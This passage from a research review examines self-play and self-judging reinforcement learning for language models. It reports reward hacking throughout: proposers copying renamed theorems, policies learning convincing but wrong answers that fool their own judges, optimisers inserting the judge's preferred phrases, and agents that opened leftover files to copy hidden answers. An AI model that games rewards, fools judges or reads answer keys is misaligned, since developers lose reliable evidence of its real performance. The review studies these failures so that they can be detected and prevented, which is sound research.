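The gated runs may have been too short to collapse. With 8 problems and 16 rollouts at each step, 700 steps give the solver about 90,000 rollouts. In Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO, accuracy began to fall only after 200,000 to 300,000 rollouts. The solver in the gated runs also saw few new problems towards the end, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Pu and colleagues describe fast learning up to step 160, slower gains from repeating stored problems up to step 440, and then stagnation. In experiments by He and colleagues, voting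 was most stable when training repeated a limited set of problems, so the shortage may have helped to prevent a collapse.

A gate of this kind also requires a way to test problems. An executor can check that a program gives the same output twice, but no comparable test exists for an ordinary word problem. R-Zero instead filters problems by the solver's success rate, and an ambiguous question can pass that filter. Such filters can still be useful. Fang and colleagues' agreement filter prevented a collapse to the answer 0, but it would not remove a question with two common readings.

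Pu and colleagues tested one 4-billion-parameter model on one type of task, predicting a program's output. They also left out one of the eight combinations of gate and rewards, the one with a strict gate, a proposer that relies on its own claims, and a gold-rewarded solver. Larger models may write fewer faulty programs, which would make the gate less important, or they may find subtler ways around it.

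### Loss of variety

A proposer can earn a high reward with a narrow range of problems. Yu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop R-Zero, measured the variety of its questions by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs.

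Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the questions became harder mainly by becoming longer. Length may also lower the repetition penalty, because a long question can differ in many words from an earlier one while asking for the same thing. Yu and colleagues show the pattern but don't test which part of the reward caused it.

Absolute Zero loses variety too, although its answers come from an executor. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the entropy of the models' outputs fell throughout training. It fell more slowly in a run that updated only the solver. The trained model did better than the original when given only a few attempts at each test problem. With many attempts, the original did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This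 pattern fits sharpening, which adds no new answers.

Training the proposer seems to contribute less than giving it varied prompts. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' experiments, the proposer's prompt contained changing examples of the model's own earlier problems and asked for something different from them. Absolute Zero averaged 46.8% on code and mathematics with this setup. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the average to 45.4%, while replacing the changing examples with a fixed prompt lowered it to 43.8%.

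### Anchoring with human problems

Yu and colleagues add human-written problems to R-Zero to keep the questions from drifting, and call the result R-Few. The proposer sees zero to five of these problems as examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and self-written problems, limited to those it solves 30% to 70% of the time.

| Training | Average for Qwen3-4B-Base | Average for Qwen3-8B-Base |
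|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| A model trained on all the human data | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The length and variety of the questions stayed stable in R-Few, which is good evidence that the examples restrained the proposer. It is less clear that self-play produced the higher scores. The full dataset has 232,000 problems, so 1% is about 2,300 and 5% about 11,600. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models can improve a great deal from far fewer labelled problems. A run on the human problems alone would show how much the self-written ones added, but Yu and colleagues don't include one. They also trained the solver for only 100 steps, so the results don't show whether anchoring prevents a later collapse.

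SPICE, another method in their comparison, has the proposer write questions from documents and takes the answers from the text. It scored 51.4% on the smaller model and 55.4% on the larger. These figures also come from a different paper, but they suggest that outside text can serve a similar purpose to human-written questions.

### Rewarding the proposer for the solver's progress

A solver can learn very different things from two equally difficult problems. A problem's value can be measured by training a copy of the solver on it and checking whether the copy improves, but this takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement from gradients instead. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a new problem with a verified solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on a set of reference problems. A small training step on the new problem lowers the reference loss roughly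 in proportion to the inner product of $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$. The proposer's reward is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which removes the effect of their lengths.

In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with gold solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the new reward beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is fairly clear, but the mathematics gain could be chance, because scores under the new reward varied by almost 3 points between runs. The new reward also used information about the kind of problem in the mathematics tests, an advantage the difficulty reward lacked.

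In the theorem-proving experiments, the proposer exploited its reward by copying theorems. It was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a related one, and the proof of the first theorem supplied the reference gradient. Copying the theorem with new variable names was an easy way to get a similar gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies, compared with fewer than 1% under the difficulty reward from iteration 40 onwards. Lean, the program that checked the proofs, could not prevent this because a proof of a renamed theorem is still valid.

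*CompassPlay* counters the copying by multiplying the cosine by a measure of novelty:

$$r=\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})\,(1-J),$$

where $J$ is the overlap between the words and symbols of the two theorems. A copy with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.95 earns 0.045, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.18. With this change, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end of the run at iteration 150.

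By then the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, and it had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. These are single runs and a difference of 21 theorems is small, so the evidence that the novelty factor stopped the copying is much stronger than the evidence that the solver ended up better.

### Exploits that remain when the answers are right

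An executor or proof checker prevents the most damaging exploit, in which a model earns a reward for a wrong answer because many rollouts share it. An executor also removes most, but not all, problems without a definite answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues run each program twice and accept it if the results match. A program that gives one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass this check in 82% of cases.

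Problems can still be ambiguous in the parts that the executor doesn't check. In Absolute Zero's third task, the solver sees half of a program's input–output pairs and a description written by the proposer, and has to reproduce the other half. Suppose the visible pairs are 1→1 and 2→4, and the description says only "transform the number". Both $x^2$ and $3x-2$ fit, but for 3 they give 9 and 7. If the hidden pair is 3→9 and the solver guesses $x^2$ in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 for a vague question. Zhao, Wu and colleagues place no constraints on the description. They don't report this exploit, but the reward would encourage it.

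A difficulty reward gives nothing for trivial problems once the solver always gets them right, but it can give a high reward for needlessly convoluted ones. Under the formula used by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5, although they write that moderately difficult problems earn the most. A program with dozens of arbitrary arithmetic steps can therefore earn a higher reward than one that requires a new idea. When Chae and colleagues moved the peak of the reward to a success rate of 50%, final accuracy fell by 2%. Such a change would not separate tedious problems from instructive ones anyway, because both can have the same success rate.

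A proof checker is similarly limited, since it checks whether the proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving. A theorem that assumes both $x>3$ and $x<2$ is valid whatever its conclusion, because no $x$ satisfies both. A solver that finds the contradiction can prove the theorem without learning anything about the conclusion.

These exploits do less harm than a wrong vote because the solver still trains on correct answers. In *CompassPlay*, even without the novelty factor, when most of the proposals were copies, the solver had proved on average about three more target theorems than the solver under the difficulty reward. The copies wasted training but did not cause a collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports a similar pattern, with self-improvement strongest under formal checks and weakest when models assess themselves.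 In R-Zero, by contrast, a proposer that finds faulty questions also corrupts the solver's reward, because the solver's answers can only be compared with each other.

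## Audits of models that judge their own answers

A code executor or a proof checker can determine whether an answer is right without relying on the model's judgment. Most questions can't be checked by such a program, so a developer may have to rely on the model to judge its own answers. Earlier results of training on these judgments are mixed. Fang and colleagues trained two models on scores the models gave their own answers, and both got worse at mathematics. The models in He and colleagues' Countdown experiment improved, even though the policy exploited the judge for a time.

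### Keeping the true answers hidden

A judge may accept more answers during training because the answers are getting better or because they are getting more persuasive. To tell these apart, an experimenter can use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the policy and the judge. A program compares each response with the known answer, and the result goes only into the experimenter's records. If the result also influenced the reward, the judge's instructions or the choice of when to stop training, the run would no longer be label-free.

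Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such an audit on GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers and can be checked reliably by exact comparison. Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. Zhou switched off the policy's usual reasoning and had it return a final answer and a short explanation in a fixed format, which held its accuracy at about 20%.

In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. Answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

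After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of the policy's answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These figures are averages over three runs. In five-round runs, which Zhou audited on 128 test questions, the judge kept accepting about 90% of answers and accuracy stayed flat.

### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the true-positive rate (the share of right answers that the judge accepts) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). The judge's pass rate is

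$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f,$$

and subtracting $a$ gives

$$p-a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t).$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so it can't exceed $1-a$.

In one of Zhou's runs, the trained policy had an accuracy of about 0.20. When it judged its own answers, its true-positive rate was 0.965 and its false-positive rate was 0.906. The pass rate was therefore $0.20\times0.965+0.80\times0.906$, or about 0.92. This exceeds the accuracy by 0.72, close to the maximum possible gap of 0.80 at that accuracy, and means that about 79% of the accepted answers were wrong.

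When the formula uses current accuracy, the bound must hold because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. The empirical finding is how close training came to the maximum. The untrained model's pass rate was already 51 points above its accuracy, and training widened that gap by about 23 points.

A judge can have a small gap and still be poor. If a policy is right 20% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 20% of its answers has a gap of zero. Such a judge can be detected by subtracting its false-positive rate from its true-positive rate, because the difference is zero when a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In the run above, this difference fell from 0.31 before training to 0.06 afterwards.

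### Why the judge accepted more answers

The training pairs help explain the result. At the untrained model's error rates, about 72% of accepted answers and 97% of rejected answers were wrong. If answers to the same question were right or wrong independently of each other, about 70% of the pairs would contain two wrong answers. The policy can learn what persuades the judge from such a pair, but not what the right answer is.

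Zhou also checked whether the judge had become more lenient. The untrained judge scored wrong answers from before and after training, in a sample of 128 test questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model. Because the judge was the same, the wrong answers must have become more convincing. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before. They looked well structured but contained arithmetic errors.

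As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact comparison to the correct answer and kept the data and algorithm the same. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. Training on the judge's verdict raised the pass rate by 14 points in this comparison and left accuracy flat. The control is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate. But even correct rewards produced little learning, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence of how much a self-judging model could learn in a larger run.

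### Other judges and panels of judges

An exploit that worked only on the policy's own judge would be easy to detect by having a second model score the answers. Zhou had several models score the same policy's answers before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
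| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the rise was much smaller for Llama. Llama also rejected more right answers, and its true-positive rate fell from 75% to 65%. It therefore became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones only partly because the wrong answers became more convincing.

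Requiring every judge on a panel to accept an answer helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to accept the same errors. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their verdicts on wrong answers were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5% of them. If the verdicts are independent only within each group, all three accept $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the convincing answers and almost none of the others, which is 36.5% of all wrong answers. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts 73% of them.

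Zhou proves a general version of this argument for any rule under which acceptance by one more judge never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal of plausibility, so it doesn't apply to a judge that checks something else, such as whether a program runs.

Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training with Llama as the only judge left a gap of 40 points, compared with 61 when the policy judged itself. Using a different model as the judge therefore helped, but not enough to make the verdict trustworthy.

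Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. They made the judges stricter so that the models would learn to abstain. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the models answered correctly. A panel of five judges from different developers, deciding by majority vote, rejected 10 or 11 of these answers. After training on the panel's verdicts, the two models were tested on new questions and refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

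After training with individual strict judges, the models refused questions about capitals even though they could answer most of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the models gave the right capital for at least 90% of the refused questions. Overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, because the models refused less often on other kinds of question. An audit that reports only averages can therefore miss a fault in the judge.

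It is less clear whether models have special difficulty detecting their own mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested two strong models as judges of answers that had passed a faulty automatic check. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an AUC of 0.62 on its own answers and 0.89 on a small model's answers. MiMo-v2.5-Pro had 0.64 on its own and 0.79 on the small model's. The paper warns against attributing the difference to self-judging, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to detect.

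### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. In the next version, the judge could see the policy's answer throughout but had to write down its own before comparing them, and the policy's answer counted as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in the sample of 128 questions.

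A stricter version hid the policy's answer from the judge. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after training. When used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented reward hacking but did not improve the model's accuracy at mathematics.

Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge, and that committing to its own answer first prevents this. The amount of calculation may matter too. The original instructions told the judge to solve the problem independently, but they also asked for the score before the explanation and limited the reply to 256 tokens. A judge that followed this order couldn't write out a calculation before scoring. The judge that committed first got 97% of the answers right, far more than the policy did without reasoning, so it had probably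 worked through the problems. A fairer test would give both judges the same room to calculate before their verdicts.

The new rule rewards the policy for matching another answer to the question, produced by the judge. This is close to a majority vote, in which the judge would sample many answers and use the most common one. Wilson and colleagues similarly rewarded the policy for matching a single random rollout, but in their case the policy supplied the label under its ordinary conditions.

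A judge that commits to its own answer can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. That limit is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the questions, but 80% for one that solves 20%, which is almost no protection. If the judge answers 12 in 60% of its attempts and the right answer, 15, in 30%, it will accept 12 twice as often as 15, and training will move the policy towards 12. If the judge's weights change along with the policy's, both could end up giving the same stock answer.

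Yue and Vance tested fixed labels chosen by an explicit vote. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and used the most common answer as the label if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Over six combinations of model and dataset, this method scored an average of 0.2 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale than training on the answer key. It also avoided most of the damage to former capitals; the models refused to name 9% and 11% of those they had known.

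On one combination the vote fell 3.4 points short, because the model was often wrong even when most of its answers agreed. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions. The vote labels also came from the model before training, so these runs don't test votes taken from the model as it trains, which led to stock answers in long training.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

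Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge without a reference answer as a hidden solver. The judge works out its own answer, is right with probability $c$, and accepts the candidate if the two agree. It therefore accepts right answers at a rate of $c$. If a question has $k$ possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the $k-1$ wrong ones, it accepts a given wrong answer at a rate of $(1-c)/(k-1)$. For a verdict of accept or reject, the AUC is

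$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12\left(1+c-\frac{1-c}{k-1}\right).$$

With four options and a judge that is right 40% of the time, the AUC is 0.60. At 25%, the accuracy of guessing, the AUC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. A judge therefore has to beat the guessing rate to be useful, but that isn't sufficient, because its mistakes may coincide with the policy's. If it reaches the same wrong answer as the policy 40% of the time instead of 20%, a judge with 40% accuracy also does no better than chance.

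The measurements broadly fit the model. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of five-option research mathematics questions, and its AUC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions, it solved 57% and its AUC was 0.74. Three small models answered between 26% and 42% of GPQA-Diamond correctly, above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs were only 0.47 to 0.55.

The first two AUCs compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Otherwise, a judge could seem accurate without reading the answers by giving high scores on easy questions, which the policy gets right more often. Without this restriction, Sonnet's AUC on the factual questions was 0.86.

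Zhou found the same dependence on ability on programming problems when judges committed to their own solutions first. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and judges selected the ones they preferred. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, increasing the number of programs from one to 16 raised the judge–truth gap from 20 points to 59 without any training, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Committing to its own solution first lowered the gap from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

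This makes the near-perfect result on GSM8K less general. The policy's accuracy there was low because Zhou had switched off its reasoning, and the judge could solve 93% of the questions. In ordinary use, a capable model usually has low accuracy because the problems are too hard for it. Its judge would often fail on them too, so committing first would give the least protection on the problems the policy most often gets wrong.

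### Where training did not fool the judge

Zhou's other experiments produced much smaller gaps when the policy was already accurate. TruthfulQA, in the last row, is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest possible gap is calculated as if accuracy stayed at its starting value.

| Experiment | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
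| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, harder version of GSM8K, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The negative gap on TruthfulQA means that the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones, and Zhou found no reward hacking there. With reasoning switched on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was low mainly because the policy gave few wrong answers, so the same judge could do far more harm on harder questions. This result comes from a single run.

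Inflation did not occur in every run, even at low accuracy. Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment with five random seeds, using Gemma-3-12B both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. The three affected runs also produced longer outputs, whereas the wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted had become shorter. The effect was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because that model initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

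All these runs were small, with 128 questions per round, and most had only two rounds. They show that self-judging can fail quickly, but they don't show how often it would fail in a large run or whether a model would eventually learn enough to narrow the gap. They also used DPO on pairs of answers, while most experiments on votes and certainty used GRPO or similar algorithms.

Yue and Vance suggest a reason why some exploits may not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, so the model had mostly memorised individual answers. Preferences about form, such as a preference for longer answers, did carry over. The answers in their experiment were a few words long, while Zhou's policy also wrote explanations. A convincing way of explaining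 can be reused on any question, which may be why Zhou's exploit carried over to the test set.

### Training runs that gained from self-judging

Reinforcement learning from self reward (RLSR) gave better results. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used a frozen copy of it as the judge. The judge received the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, so the policy's explanation couldn't influence the verdict.

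Simonds and colleagues first tried Countdown with four versions of the judge's instructions. With three of them, the judge rejected most wrong answers early in training, but the policy then learned to fool it and the true reward declined. With the most explicit version, the policy improved by about 20% over its starting score, similar to a run in which a program checked the answers. They had developed these instructions step by step to reduce false positives, which they measured with a formal checker. A developer without such a checker couldn't have known which of the four versions would keep the policy from fooling the judge.

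Simonds and colleagues then moved to integrals. On simple integrals, the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10% of answers, and the model still improved. Part of the early improvement was in formatting. The false-positive rate rose slowly during training, although some of the supposed errors were correct answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read. When the model also wrote its own practice problems, its score on the MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam rose to 43%. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement, which is less than two of the exam's 20 problems.

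In another run, GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning. The Qwen model's exam score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. A judge can evidently improve a model that already solves the problems better than the judge does. The hidden-solver model doesn't predict this, but Chen and colleagues exclude tasks where answers are easy to check. Differentiating a proposed integral is often much easier than finding it, and Countdown expressions are also easy to check.

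The judges' error rates also help to reconcile the two studies. If acceptance depends only on whether an answer is right, the judge's errors act like random flips of the gold reward. When rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, these errors shrink the expected update to $t-f$ of its size without changing its direction, where $t$ and $f$ are the fractions of right and wrong answers the judge accepts. With errors of 10% in both directions, the update keeps 80% of its size. With the judge in Zhou's experiment, it would have kept 31% before training and 6% afterwards. This calculation ignores that some wrong answers are more persuasive than others, which a policy can exploit.

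Self-judging has worked best when the judge could easily check the final answer and its instructions made it do so. It failed when the judge had to score a plausible solution without working out the answer. Simonds and colleagues' three failed prompts show that an easy check offers no protection unless the judge carries it out properly. The researchers found GPT-4o much harder to fool than Qwen2.5-7B, but they leave open whether judges or the policies that exploit them will improve faster.

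Small changes in the instructions can also reverse a judge's bias. When Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B select programs under a strict instruction, its pass rate was 11 points below the true rate. Under a more lenient instruction, its pass rate for the same programs was 72 points above the true rate.

### Superficial text and the first flaw to appear

Some judges accept responses that contain no solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often seven judges accepted meaningless or manipulative text as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. One judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted a lone "{" for 63% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" for 61%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model, accepted the "{" for 85% but accepted almost no other text of this kind. These judges could compare each response with the correct answer, which a model judging its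 own answers cannot do.

Lyu and colleagues then asked which of these flaws a policy would exploit first. A flaw affects training only if the policy produces the text and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times \mathrm{FPR}.$$

The expected number of rewards that a text wrongly earns per training step is $N \hat p \,\mathrm{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of responses in the step, $\hat p$ is the share that consist of the text, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a text that makes up 4% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards. A text that makes up 0.3% and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time earns fewer than one, so training should find the first text sooner.

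Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first text to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified that text in six runs, and the policy's habits alone in two. But exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the first text later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of responses to these problems, so an accepted trick received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems, where they accepted about two-thirds. Stock answers also win votes most easily on hard problems.

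To make exploitation likely within 300 steps, Lyu and colleagues first taught their 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce texts that exploit known flaws. Before this training, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained such a text, and runs without the training showed no exploitation. Their method is therefore better at predicting which known flaw a run will find first than whether an ordinary run will find one. It also can't cover flaws nobody has thought to test, such as rewarding a neat explanation that contains an arithmetic error.

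### Observations from self-improving agents

Similar failures occur when a system optimizes a model's instructions instead of its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. One model rewrote an agent's instructions, another judged the results, and the system kept the changes that scored best.

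In one compliance test, the optimising model added stock phrases in the judge's preferred vocabulary to the agent's explanations. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, although the agent became no better at finding defects. No weights had changed, so this kind of exploit doesn't require reinforcement learning.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated the quality of code. Four rounds of changes to its scoring instructions didn't help. Having it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 23 to 28 of the 54 code repositories (42.6% to 51.9%), but the judge had already matched 25 with its original instructions. For 39 of the repositories, the reference ratings came from a model calibrated against human experts. The result fits the suspicion that Zhou's judge did worse because it gave its score first, but it is too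 small to confirm it.

Wahi's systems now run mechanical checks on every proposed change, and a judge's approval can't override them. Six changes passed these checks and won a reviewing model's approval but still lowered measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reversed all six. These results come from single runs on one family of models, mostly with fewer than 20 test cases per task.

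The agents being tested must also have no access to the hidden answers. In some early runs, they opened files left over from previous tests and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% once Wahi removed their access to the files. The cheating was discovered because the agents also passed a case with a faulty answer key, which marked an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation of the contract rules.

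## Studies of open-ended tasks with no checkable answer

Zhou used questions with known answers, and so could show that a judge was accepting wrong ones. Developers most need a substitute for an answer key in tasks that don't have one, such as essays, advice and conversation.

Majority voting can't supply a reference answer for open-ended tasks. If a policy writes 16 essays on the same topic, no two will match exactly, so each gets one vote. Treating all 16 as winners gives them the same reward, which makes every advantage zero, and breaking the tie at random rewards an essay regardless of its quality. Certainty rewards and self-judging rewards can still be computed, because both methods can score any text.

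Reward hacking is also harder to detect in these tasks. Essays have no measurable accuracy, so researchers can't compute a judge–truth gap. They have to use ratings from people, which are expensive, or from a second model, which may share the training reward's biases. Suppose the training judge adds a point whenever a response doubles in length, and the evaluator adds half a point. A policy that doubles the length of its responses without improving their content then scores higher on both, and the experiment appears to have succeeded.

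### Missing answers and expensive answers

In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues distinguish between reference answers that are unavailable, expensive to obtain and difficult to verify. The distinction matters for audits because a developer can pay to check a sample of expensive answers, such as whether a proposed drug works, which may take a clinical trial to find out. The developer can then use the audits that Moya and colleagues studied. A poem about autumn has no correct answer to check against. The best available standard is readers' opinions, and because readers disagree, even an excellent judge would often differ from any one of them.

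Many responses combine matters of taste with facts that can be checked. Readers may disagree about whether a travel plan sounds enjoyable, but they can look up whether the museum opens on Mondays. Checking these facts can reveal that a policy's responses are becoming less accurate as they become more pleasant to read, even if nobody can define the ideal travel plan.

### Voting by meaning

One way to rescue voting is to reward responses that are close in meaning instead of identical. *Semantic Voting* (2025) does this with a small embedding model, a separate network that turns each response into a vector so that similar meanings get similar vectors. The score of a response is its average similarity to the others. With $e_i$ as the vector for response $i$ and cosine as the measure of similarity, this is

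$$r_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Suppose a user's flight has been cancelled the day before a job interview, and the policy writes four pieces of advice. Three are specific and different from each other. The fourth is general enough to resemble all of them. With invented but geometrically possible similarities, the scores are:

| Response | Similarity to the other three | Reward | Advantage |
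|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the employer for a video interview | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Take the night train | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Make the airline rebook you with a competitor | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Stay calm, contact the people involved and consider your options | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | +0.15 |

The least useful response scores highest, and dividing by the standard deviation would raise its advantage to +1.73. An ordinary vote protects against exploits that are still rare, but under semantic voting the bland answer wins even though it appears only once, because it lies in the middle of the group. Semantic voting still gives a low score to a response that is unlike the others in every way, which keeps some of the protection against strange outputs but also penalises an unusually good idea.

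The reward makes more sense when good responses should all mean roughly the same thing, as in translation or summarising, because an outlier is then more likely to be a mistake. *Semantic Voting* reports matching or beating self-judging with 0.1% to 5% of the compute. An embedding model may not favour confident or elaborate answers as a judge model does. But the self-judging baseline is easy to exploit, and a policy that gave every user the same vague advice would earn the maximum semantic-voting reward.

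### A model that grades its own responses

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, is the best-known work on self-judging for open-ended tasks and is older than most of the experiments on mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a response, then trained it further in repeated rounds. In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the policy wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO training. The updated policy wrote and judged the responses in the next round.

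They measured progress on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human data | 9.94% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-judging | 15.38% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds of self-judging | 20.44% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the responses also became more than twice as long. Longer responses may contain more useful detail, but model judges also tend to prefer them for their length alone, so the policy's judge and GPT-4 could both have rewarded padding. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not settle whether reward hacking occurred. They also used another model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training, so model preferences influenced the choice of checkpoint.

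Three of the researchers also compared pairs of responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each response. The later models had a larger advantage over the baseline. This is better evidence than GPT-4's judgments, but the sample is small, and people can also prefer a longer answer without checking it.

Tests with fixed answers don't have this bias, and the model did slightly worse on most of them. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of hard science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. It stayed at 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These results suggest that the higher win rate didn't come from better knowledge or reasoning, though they don't mean that the model's advice or essays got worse.

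The judge also seemed to improve, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs of responses rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Because people had written those responses, the test couldn't show whether the judge had become more likely to overrate the policy's own responses, which were getting longer.

### Training the judge as well

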